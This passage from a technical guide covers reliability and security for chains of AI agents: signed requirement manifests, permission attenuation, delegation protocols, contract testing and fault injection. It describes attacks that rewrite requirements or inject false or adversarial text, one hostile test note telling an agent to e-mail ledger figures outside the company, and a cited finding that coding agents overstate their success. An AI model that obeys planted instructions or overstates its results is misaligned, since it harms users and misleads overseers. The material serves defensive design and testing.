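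| Limits | 5 tool calls and 3 minutes |
| If this is impossible | Name the problem and give no amount for North |

The message leaves out finance's total because A could use it to choose a figure for North that makes the sum match, and the reconciliation would then no longer be an independent check. A only reads files, so it can repeat its work without an idempotency key or a compensating action.

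Meanwhile, B may collect past sales, test its forecasting method on earlier quarters and draft its growth assumption. It must not produce the company forecast yet, because its precondition requires all three amounts. If B has already started from 5,004,200 euros, the orchestrator must tell B which input to discard and which results depended on that input. C can write the sections that use no sales figures.

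If B has already e-mailed a forecast to the company's managers, restarting B won't recall the message, so the team has to send a corrected forecast and a second e-mail that explicitly withdraws the first. If A's second attempt also fails, the orchestrator asks finance for North's figure and keeps the report in draft until finance answers.

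## Keeping requirements and permissions intact along a chain of agents

The orchestrator could correct A's work because it still had the contract. An agent three handoffs further on has only what the agents before it passed along. A requirement may have disappeared by accident, as often happens in summaries, or somebody may have changed it on purpose. An attacker who controls one agent in the chain could turn the ban on publishing West's sales into a recommendation. C might publish the figure in either case, but accidental loss and deliberate tampering need different remedies.

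Listing requirements explicitly, in a form that code can check, helps guard against losing them by accident. But if an attacker has altered the list, the code will enforce the altered version. A digital signature reveals any change made after signing, but it doesn't show whether the list was complete when it was signed.

### A signed list of requirements

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues combine the two remedies in a signed requirement manifest. Their orchestrator is the only agent that reads the user's request. Two workers each propose some of the settings the user asked for, and an agent called the merger makes the final decision. In one task, the request says that if a security review is on, a vendor's remote access must be off. The manifest works as follows:

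1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word and adds a predicate that code can test. Here it is $s = 1 \Rightarrow v = 0$, where $s$ is the setting for the review and $v$ the setting for remote access.
2. A program drops any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose predicate is invalid.
3. The program puts the remaining items into a standard format, adds an identifier for the task, and signs the list with a key that no model ever sees.
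4. When the list arrives, a program checks its signature, format and task identifier. If the signature is wrong, the system refuses to act before the workers start.
5. The program tests the merger's decision against every predicate.
6. If the decision breaks a requirement, the merger gets a list of the broken items and one chance to repair it. If the new decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

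Let $m$ be the manifest, $\sigma$ its signature, $P_i$ its predicates and $a$ the merger's decision. The system acts only if

$$\text{Valid}(m, \sigma) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_i P_i(a)$$

The original request does not appear in this condition, so if the orchestrator writes a wrong predicate, the program will enforce it.

A manifest for the quarterly report could quote the West ledger's restriction, "not for publication before finance signs off", and pair it with the predicate $w = 1 \Rightarrow f = 1$, where $w$ is 1 if the report prints West's figure and $f$ is 1 if finance has approved it. The program would have to look for the quotation in the ledger, because the restriction is not in the user's request. The report also needs a predicate for the company total. The quotation doesn't mention the total, so the orchestrator would have to work out that it reveals West's sales.

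### What checking and signing each add

Chen and colleagues preregistered their experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before running it. They generated 48 tasks about IT access, financial approvals and new suppliers. Each task had three settings, two mandatory requirements and some preferences that conflicted with one of the requirements.

They ran every task with six forms of handoff under five conditions, making 1,440 runs with the main model, Qwen3-8B. One condition had no interference, and in another an intermediary only shortened the handoff. The other three were attacks: the intermediary rewrote a requirement, false information reached a worker, or false information reached the merger. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision, meaning one that broke at least one of the user's requirements.

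| Handoff | No attack | Rewritten requirement | False information to a worker | False information to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Fixed fields | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Fixed fields and a model checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
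| Signed manifest with the correct requirements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4 percent with fixed fields to 9.0 percent with signed manifests, a drop of 60.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 51.4 to 69.4). But the agents did not make more correct decisions. In 144 attacked runs each, fixed fields produced 44 correct decisions and 100 unsafe ones, while signed manifests produced 43 correct decisions, 13 unsafe ones, 85 refusals and 3 technical failures. The manifests therefore mostly turned unsafe decisions into refusals, which is a good tradeoff for payments but less useful for urgent tasks.

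Signing made a difference only when the intermediary rewrote a requirement. The unsigned manifest did badly in that case because the program enforced the altered predicate. The zero for signed manifests follows from the design, because any change to a signed list invalidates the signature. The system refused to act in 97.9 percent of those runs, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work. In the other conditions, the improvement over fixed fields came from checking the decision in code.

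A signature also rules out harmless changes, because an intermediary can't shorten or reformat a signed list without invalidating the signature. This caused little trouble in the experiment, where the intermediary was told to keep the format and the system rejected only 2.1 percent of the signed manifests that the intermediary had handled. A system that summarises more aggressively would reject more manifests, so its manifests should bypass the summariser.

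The runs used a single secret key for both signing and checking, so anyone who had the key could forge a list, and a signature couldn't prove which agent had made it. With a key pair, the signer keeps one key private and others check signatures with the public one. The researchers later replayed 832 stored manifests with a separate pair for each orchestrator, and every verdict stayed the same.

### The code verifier against a model checker

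The researchers also had a language model judge the same decisions as the code verifier, using the same information, without letting its verdict affect the run. When false information reached a worker or the merger, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 78.7 percent of them and the model caught 59.0 percent. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's. A better model or prompt might narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test one.

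The code missed violations because it could check only what the orchestrator had put in the manifest. Without an attack, the orchestrator correctly captured 85.1 percent of the requirements, but only 70.4 percent of the manifest's items matched a real requirement. Of 139 items, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory, which can cause needless refusals.

When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, the system made no unsafe decisions under any condition. Correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8 to 60.4 percent. The system still refused in the remaining 39.6 percent of runs. In those runs the merger broke a requirement, received the list of broken items and failed again, because a correct manifest doesn't help a model that is too weak to solve the task.

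Checking in code takes microseconds, but the manifest adds text to every later prompt. Averaged over all five conditions, signed manifests used 1.25 times as many tokens as fixed fields. That figure includes tokens used by the model checker, which a real system could leave out.

### A mixed result on other models

The benefits were narrower with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, which the researchers tested on 36 of the tasks.

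| Model | Handoff | Correct, no attack | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, rewritten requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed manifest | 43.8% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed fields | 97.2% | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed manifest | 63.9% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Fixed fields | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed manifest | 77.8% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

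These models seldom broke a requirement when nobody interfered, so there were few violations for the manifest to prevent. It also introduced new errors, because the program enforced items that the orchestrator had recorded wrongly. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator produced no usable manifest for 8 of the 36 tasks. In three of these, the program could not read the format of the model's output, a problem that better software could probably fix.

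Neither model made enough unsafe first decisions for a fair comparison of the two checkers. But with gpt-oss-20b, letting a model checker decide didn't reduce unsafe decisions when the requirement had been rewritten. They stayed at 83.3 percent, which makes sense because the checker had only the rewritten version to compare them with.

A small test of GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, showed the same pattern. With fixed fields, the model made no unsafe decisions in 12 tasks without an attack, but when an attack rewrote a requirement, it followed the altered version in 58.3 percent of runs. With a signed manifest, it refused in all 12. For a model that already follows requirements reliably, the main reason to use a manifest is protection against tampering.

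### Corruption before signing

A signature can't protect the request before the orchestrator has extracted the requirements. In a follow-up, the researchers added one adversarial line to the text the orchestrator read. The line passed the quotation check because it was part of the request the orchestrator received. The researchers then applied a set of checks, placed between extraction and signing, to the recorded runs.

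| Model | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, corrupted before signing | Unsafe after adding the checks | Ordinary requests that the checks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |

Every unsafe decision in the third column came from a manifest that was already corrupt when the program signed it, so the attacker's version carried a valid signature.

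The new checks test, among other things, whether each item comes from the user's own text, whether its wording expresses an obligation, and whether the manifest covers every obligation in the request. The coverage check mattered most. All 76 unsafe decisions that the checks blocked had left part of the user's text uncovered, and labelling which text came from the user changed no verdicts.

Of the 22 ordinary requests that the checks refused with Qwen, 7 would otherwise have ended in an unsafe decision, 11 had already ended in a refusal or failure, and 4 would have ended correctly. The share of correct decisions on ordinary requests fell by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen and 2.8 with gpt-oss-20b, and did not change with gemma-4-12b.

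The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because the attacks came from three fixed templates and the researchers drew on those same templates for the checks' word lists. They did not test attackers who adapt. For important tasks, they recommend having the user confirm the list of requirements before the program signs it, or extracting the requirements a second time and comparing the two lists item by item. They have not tested either safeguard. User confirmation seems safer, because the same corrupted text could mislead both extractions.

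The study used only small models and synthetic tasks whose requirements were easy to express as predicates. A manifest could include a predicate for whether C prints West's figure, but not one for "choose a sensible growth rate". The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may extract requirements more accurately.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Unlike a manifest, which sets the requirements a decision must satisfy, permissions determine what an agent can do, and they can grow by accident along a chain. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to open the West ledger asks for the quarterly report. The orchestrator runs under a company account that can open all three ledgers. If A inherits the orchestrator's access, the employee can obtain West's figure by asking for the report.

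This is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a caller who lacks that authority. Song's rule that a subagent may do no more than its parent or the original requester prevents this. Tomašev and colleagues add that the subagent should get only the part it needs for its subtask. Let $U$ be the user's rights, $R_k$ the rights of the agent at step $k$ of the chain, and $N_{k+1}$ what the next agent's task requires. Together, the two rules give

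$$R_{k+1} = N_{k+1} \cap R_k \cap U$$

| Right | Employee | Orchestrator | A's task needs it | A receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the North and South ledgers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the West ledger | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send e-mail outside the company | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A can then return two amounts and name the gap, and the orchestrator can ask finance to supply or authorise the third.

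The system has to compute these rights itself, because an agent could misstate its own authority by mistake or under an attacker's influence. If the first agent's rights already lie within the user's, intersecting with $U$ again at each later handoff matters only if the user loses a right partway through the work. In Song's design, if the system refuses an agent's action, the agent may not try it through another tool or agent, and an agent created during the work starts with no rights of its own.

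Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions to specify the operation, such as reading certain rows of a table. For sensitive systems, they would grant access only while the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes an internet standard for enforcing this across several companies with signed tokens. A token lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. Its holder can create a token with the same or narrower authority for the next agent, up to a maximum number of handoffs. For example, an orchestrator that may pay suppliers up to 1,000 euros could give a subagent a token for payments of up to 800 euros to one translator.

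Before a tool runs, a program checks every token in the chain back to the first issuer's public key. The agent must also prove that it holds the last token's private key. OAuth, the usual standard for granting software access, lets a program exchange a token for a narrower one, but the program has to contact the authorisation server each time. Niyikiza's tokens can be narrowed without contacting a server, which helps when agents call tools in quick succession or belong to different organisations.

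Narrow permissions don't control what agents tell one another. If finance lets agent A read the West ledger, A can put a figure from it in a note to agent C, even though C has no access to the ledger. The orchestrator still has to withhold the figure or pass on the restriction.

### Who answers for a subcontractor's work

Suppose the orchestrator (A) hires a translation agent (B) for the finished report, and B hires a third agent (C) to format the tables. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a chain as A → B → C. If C drops a row, the orchestrator has no contract with C.

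Under their proposal, B answers to A for the whole task, including the part it gave to C, and must check C's work before using it. If the missing row causes A a loss, A claims against B under the contract between A and B, and B can then claim against C under its own contract with C.

Evidence is passed along the chain in the same way. B gives A its own work, together with signed statements about C's. A checks B's work directly, then checks the statements to confirm that B verified C's part. A therefore doesn't have to monitor C, which it may not have access to, but this works only if B is a competent checker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's checking process.

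A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often overstate their success, and signing an overstated report would only make it easier to tell who was responsible. In the example, A could guard against this by comparing a few of C's tables with the originals.

In a long chain, the person who made the request can't reasonably audit the tenth subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. A permanent record should show who delegated what to whom.

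Human approval can also become a formality. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain just to take the blame for results they can't control, and against asking for approval so often that people stop checking what they approve. The finance director should therefore have the evidence at hand when deciding whether to release West's figure, but should not have to approve every handoff between A, B and C in the quarterly report.

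These rules are a proposal, and no experiment or legal ruling supports them. They also work only if someone can pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit money before it starts work, but a contract between companies would still have to name the company behind each agent.

### What current protocols sign

The A2A protocol lets an agent sign its card, which describes its skills and gives its address. Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. According to Chen and colleagues, A2A has no equivalent field for protecting messages or finished work, and they suggest adding a signed requirement manifest. Encryption between two services doesn't fill this gap, because it ends at each agent, so an agent in the middle can change a message before sending it on.

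AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed mandates to authorise payments. Chen and colleagues cite research in which misleading product descriptions led agents to make validly signed purchases that the user had not intended. The signature protects the transaction but not the decision behind it, just as signing a manifest does not repair one that was already corrupt.

A2A can also pause a task until someone authorises an action, and an agent can pass the authorisation request up the chain. Ghumare notes that the pause itself grants no permission, and that an approval for one interruption does not cover later messages. Credentials should travel outside the chain, since every agent in it could otherwise read them. *A2ABreak* (2026) found 11 weaknesses in the specification itself that an attacker could exploit without breaking its rules, so following the protocol correctly doesn't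 make a system secure.

### What standards bodies proposed in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft plan in February for a project on the identity and permissions of agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking agents to the users they act for, managing their access and logging their actions, but they set no rules. They ask, for example, how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The company total in the quarterly report raises the same difficulty with combined data.

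The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk on NIST's next steps.

In June, the OAuth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, added agents acting for users to its remit. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft, counts several dozen individual proposals on agents' identity or delegation. It also notes that no standard defines a portable, unchangeable record of which agent used whose credentials, for what, and through which chain.

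Niyikiza's tokens are one such proposal. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which a program can check, without contacting a server, that each agent has no more authority than the one before it. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and neither is a standard.

A company that runs all its agents on one system can already use its own software to compute each agent's rights and sign its manifests. Using another company's agent is harder because both companies need to accept the same tokens and signatures. NIST's project would start with agents inside a single organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

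## Testing the connections between agents before release

A valid token lets A open a ledger, but B may still be unable to use what A returns. Developers can check this before release with test ledgers. *Testing Strategies in a Microservice Architecture* (Clemson, 2014) describes how programmers do such checks for software made of many small services. The table shows how the usual kinds of test apply to the quarterly report.

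| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test: one small part | Code converts 4,200 thousand euros to 4,200,000 euros | Whether A gives that code the right unit |
| Component test: one agent, with stand-ins for everything around it | A reads three prepared ledgers | Differences between the stand-ins and the real thing |
| Integration test: two connected parts | B starts from a delivery that A has just made | Faults elsewhere in the chain |
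| End-to-end test: the whole system | The orchestrator and its agents write a full report | Rare cases, and which connection caused a failure |

A test double replaces a real component and returns prepared answers. It can also fail on command, which is useful because a real component seldom times out when a tester needs it to. But the real component may change while the double stays the same, so Martin Fowler's *Contract Test* (2011) recommends regularly comparing their answers and suggests that a daily comparison is often enough.

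The Home Office's *Test pyramid*, a standard for British government software, recommends only a few end-to-end tests because they are complex and take a lot of work to maintain. It adds that AI systems may need more.

### Letting the receiver write the test

Consumer-driven contract tests check a connection without running both sides together. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) explains the idea with a product search service that two applications use. Each search result showed whether the product was in stock. Checking stock required a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system, and neither application used the result. But removing the field would have broken both applications, because each validated every message against the full schema.

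Robinson proposes that each receiver check only what it uses and give those checks to the sender as tests. The sender's developers can then see which fields they can drop and which receivers a change would break. This works best within one company or a closed group, where the sender's developers can influence how others use their service.

The tool Pact automates the process:

1. The receiver's developers record the smallest message it needs and test that it handles that message correctly.
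2. Pact saves these expectations in a file.
3. The sender's developers run each new version against the file. It passes if its message contains at least what the receiver needs.
4. Before releasing a version, each team checks a shared server to see whether it is compatible with the versions already running.

The British government's payment service adopted contract tests because testing the whole system together took too many resources. *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019) reports more confidence that services would work together, but also a more complicated build process.

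tianpan.co's *Prompt Contract Testing*, a practitioner's article, proposes the same arrangement for agents, with the sender's developers running the receiver's cases whenever they change a prompt. Agents require two adjustments. Pact's documentation recommends tests that don't depend on specific data, but such a test would accept 4,200 as North's sales. A test for agents has to fix the input and check the values. Also, an ordinary program ignores fields it doesn't use, while a language model reads the whole message. A new field from A could change B's forecast, so B's developers should also run B on the new deliveries.

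### A test for the link from A to B

Suppose A sometimes rounds its figures, so a developer adds a line to its prompt: "Return every figure exactly as it appears in the ledger." B's developers have already supplied test ledgers and a list of what B relies on.

| What B relies on | A with the old prompt | A with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One entry each for North, South and West | Pass | Pass |
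| Every amount is a number | Pass | Pass |
| North's amount is 4,200,000 euros | Pass | **Fail: 4,200** |
| South's amount is 3,100,000 euros | Pass | Pass |
| If a ledger won't open, its amount is empty and its lookup is "failed" | Pass | Pass |

The failed test blocks the new prompt and shows A's developers that B depends on the conversion. They would run the same test if they changed the model but kept the prompt. The acceptance gate would probably reject the delivery too, but only on the day the report was due.

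B doesn't use the restriction on West, so its test would pass even if A stopped reporting restrictions. C's developers need their own test to check that A reports them, and a new version of A has to pass both tests.

B's developers can also test B separately by giving it a saved delivery from A. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses a similar technique, in which scripted replies bring a conversation to a chosen point before the real model takes over.

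### When the same test passes and fails

A may convert North's sales correctly in one run and not in the next. Two measures describe this variation over $k$ trials of the same case. **pass@k** counts a case as solved if at least one trial succeeds, and **pass^k** only if all of them do. Let $x_{cj}$ be 1 if trial $j$ of case $c$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. For $N$ cases,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} x_{cj}$$

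If every trial succeeds independently with probability 0.95, then for $k = 5$

$$\text{pass}^5 = 0.95^5 \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{pass@}5 = 1 - 0.05^5 \approx 0.9999997$$

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the right attempt, as a proof checker can. B normally receives a single delivery, so pass^k is the better measure for a handoff. It also shows how failures are distributed. If A always succeeds on 19 cases and always fails on the twentieth, it still averages 95 percent, but its pass^5 is 95 percent instead of 77. The developers then have one specific case to fix.

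Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate $q$ still consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Song requires safety rules to hold in every trial, but uses only three to five trials per case. A case that fails one time in ten would pass all five trials 59 percent of the time. Using more cases helps. With twenty cases of five trials each, passing all 100 trials would limit the failure rate to about 3 percent if the trials were independent. If repeats of a case always gave the same result, they would count as only 20 trials, and the limit would be 14 percent.

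Deterministic checks need far fewer trials. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) found that checks in code stayed stable when developers replaced the model, but the checks no longer protected readers when developers removed the code gate.

To compare two versions of an agent, Song uses McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where their results differ. If the new version passes $n_{01}$ cases that the old one failed, and fails $n_{10}$ that the old one passed, the statistic is

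$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

Suppose a new version of A fixes two cases and breaks nine. The statistic is 3.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. The developers should still examine the nine broken cases, especially if one of them discloses West's sales.

### The four tiers of Agentic Behavior Engineering

Running the real model many times on every case is expensive. Song's method, Agentic Behavior Engineering, therefore divides testing into four tiers:

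| Tier | What runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code around the model, with prepared model replies | Check schemas and permissions, and that every contract rule has a scenario and a check |
| 2 | The real model on 5 to 15 percent of the cases, including every safety case | Stop a faulty change before it joins the main program |
| 3 | The real model on all cases, with generated variations and hostile inputs | Measure pass@k and pass^k |
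| 4 | The old and new versions on a protected set of cases | Decide whether to release |

Developers have no routine access to the protected cases, so they can't tune prompts to them. Song also advises against using a weaker model to save money in the second tier, since models differ in how well they follow instructions.

The stand-ins match each request by its arguments, whatever the order of calls. Suppose a recording contains North's ledger first and South's second. If a new version of A opens South first, a stand-in that replays the recording in order returns North's figures, and the test fails even though A made no error. A stand-in that looks up the requested file returns the right ledger in either order. The recording can't supply a valid answer to a request that nobody recorded, so Song recommends confirming improvements on a small share of live work.

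Every contract needs four kinds of scenario. For A, they could be:

- **Normal:** all three ledgers are readable and the dates are clear.
- **Boundary:** one ledger has no entries for the quarter.
- **Failure:** the West ledger won't open, and the orchestrator presses A for a best guess.
- **Hostile:** a note in a ledger tells A to e-mail the figures to an outside address.

When an agent fails in operation, an expert removes any sensitive data and turns the failure into a regression case, which later versions must pass. Developers may retire the case after a review if the contract changes, but may not drop it just so a release can pass.

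Results for each scenario should stay separate, because an average can hide a serious fault. Song gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a new prompt raises an agent's overall score from 91.0 to 93.5 percent but makes the agent publish three reviews containing personal data.

Song has not measured what the four tiers cost or how many faults they catch. At minimum, Song recommends one contract, 8 to 20 scenarios, tests of the code around the model, and one repeatable run with stand-ins. That would be a sensible start for the quarterly report.

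### Breaking a handoff on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately damaging a message or service to see how the system responds. The table lists seven faults to try on A's delivery.

| Fault | What the tester changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Deletes West's amount | B waits, and the orchestrator asks A for the amount |
| Changed unit | Replaces 4,200,000 with 4,200 but leaves the label "euros" | The gate finds that the sum doesn't match finance's total |
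| Stale data | Sends last quarter's delivery | The gate rejects its dates and ledger versions |
| Timeout | Holds the delivery until after the deadline | The orchestrator retries within its limit and accepts only one delivery |
| Contradictory reports | Adds a second delivery with different sales for South | The orchestrator checks the ledger instead of choosing or averaging |
| Old schema version | Sends a delivery from before the unit field existed | Code converts it by a known rule or rejects it |
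| Dropped constraint | Changes West's restriction to "none found" | The gate finds the restriction in the ledger and holds C |

Each test also needs a run without the fault, because a gate that rejects every message would pass all seven tests. The tester should change one thing at a time and confirm that the damaged message arrived.

### What fault injection has found

The largest of these studies, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran 100 tasks more than 29,000 times in total, with three models and three arrangements of agents. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2 percent of the affected runs failed. In some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the required evidence had not arrived, so the share of wrong answers was probably lower.

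A failure was silent if the damaged message caused no immediate rejection or stop. Among failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

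*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern by altering what tools returned to five agent configurations. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each type of tool failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each type of faulty data. Testers should therefore spend most of their effort on damaged messages that still look normal, such as a delivery with the wrong unit.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a second route for information helps. In one of three arrangements, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent a copy directly to the agent making the decision. This arrangement succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs with faults, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 percent for the other two. The advantage came almost entirely from faults that damaged one copy and left the other intact. When the researchers damaged every route in a follow-up test, all 18 runs failed.

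Changing the model recovered 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failures, while switching to the two-route arrangement recovered 19.3 to 27.0 percent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. In 1,350 runs, the larger of two gpt-oss models kept no more of its normal score when faults occurred than the smaller one did. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, so a better model may help more than these results suggest.

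The right protection depends on the fault. In a smaller experiment, resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0 to 100 percent when messages were lost or duplicated. This did little for faulty evidence, and resending corrupted evidence only repeated the error. When part of the evidence was missing, checking it and fetching it again from the source raised success from 55.6 to 100 percent.

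In one set of runs with two routes and no protection, every run succeeded, but in 97.2 percent of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A fault-injection test should therefore check what B accepted as well as what C finally wrote.

### When a prompt, model or schema changes

Song records the prompts, models, tools and schemas of each release in one list, so that developers can restore them together. If a provider withdraws a model, its replacement counts as a new release and has to pass the tests again, even though no code has changed.

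A newer model may be worse at a particular handoff. *ContractBench* (2026) tested 38 model variants on tasks such as using a signed link without altering it and before it expires. The best model scored 77.8 percent, and performance fell and then rose across the GPT-5 generations.

Providers can also change a model's behaviour without announcing a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of routing errors in 2025 that affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In their small test, a database function from that model passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a hidden change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times. A function that failed one run in five would pass three runs in a row about half the time, so ordinary variation could explain the result.

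Changes to a schema need a transition period. If A's developers want to rename the amount field, A can send the amount under both names until B and C have switched, then drop the old name. During the change, A and B may be running different versions, so the developers should test the old A with the new B and the new A with the old B. Runs already in progress can finish with the versions they started with.

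### What to watch after release

Passing every test shows only that the system handled the tested cases. *DSA* (2026), which describes a system of agents for researching stocks, reports that all 596 tests in a selected group passed, but warns that this doesn't establish that the financial analysis is correct. Tests of A would reveal the new East region only if someone had thought to include such a case.

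A service can also change its behaviour while its declared interface stays the same. *ToolContractGate* (2026) detects changes to an approved interface file by comparing digital fingerprints, but treats hidden changes in behaviour as a separate problem. Rerunning a fixed set of contract tests every day would help find these behaviour changes.

The orchestrator's operator should track how many deliveries each gate rejects, separately for each handoff and version. A sudden fall matters as much as a rise, because the gate may have stopped working. The operator should also have a person check a random sample of accepted deliveries in full, since the rejection counts don't include faulty deliveries that the gate accepted.

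Song recommends comparing every live run with the contract and the scenarios. The right correction depends on what the comparison shows:

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| The contract and a scenario cover the situation, but the agent failed | The program, prompt or data source |
| The contract covers it, but no scenario does | The scenarios |
| The contract is unclear or doesn't cover it | The contract, with its owner's approval |

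Monitoring needs its own tests. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults, removes the labels that identify them, and tests whether the remaining records are enough to find the cause. An operator could do the same with a copy of the quarterly system, for example by changing North's unit and asking a colleague to find the fault from the logs.

Live monitoring will produce little evidence about a quarterly report, since collecting 60 reports would take 15 years. The developers can instead replay ledgers from past quarters, for which finance already has the correct totals, and still have a person check each new report in full.
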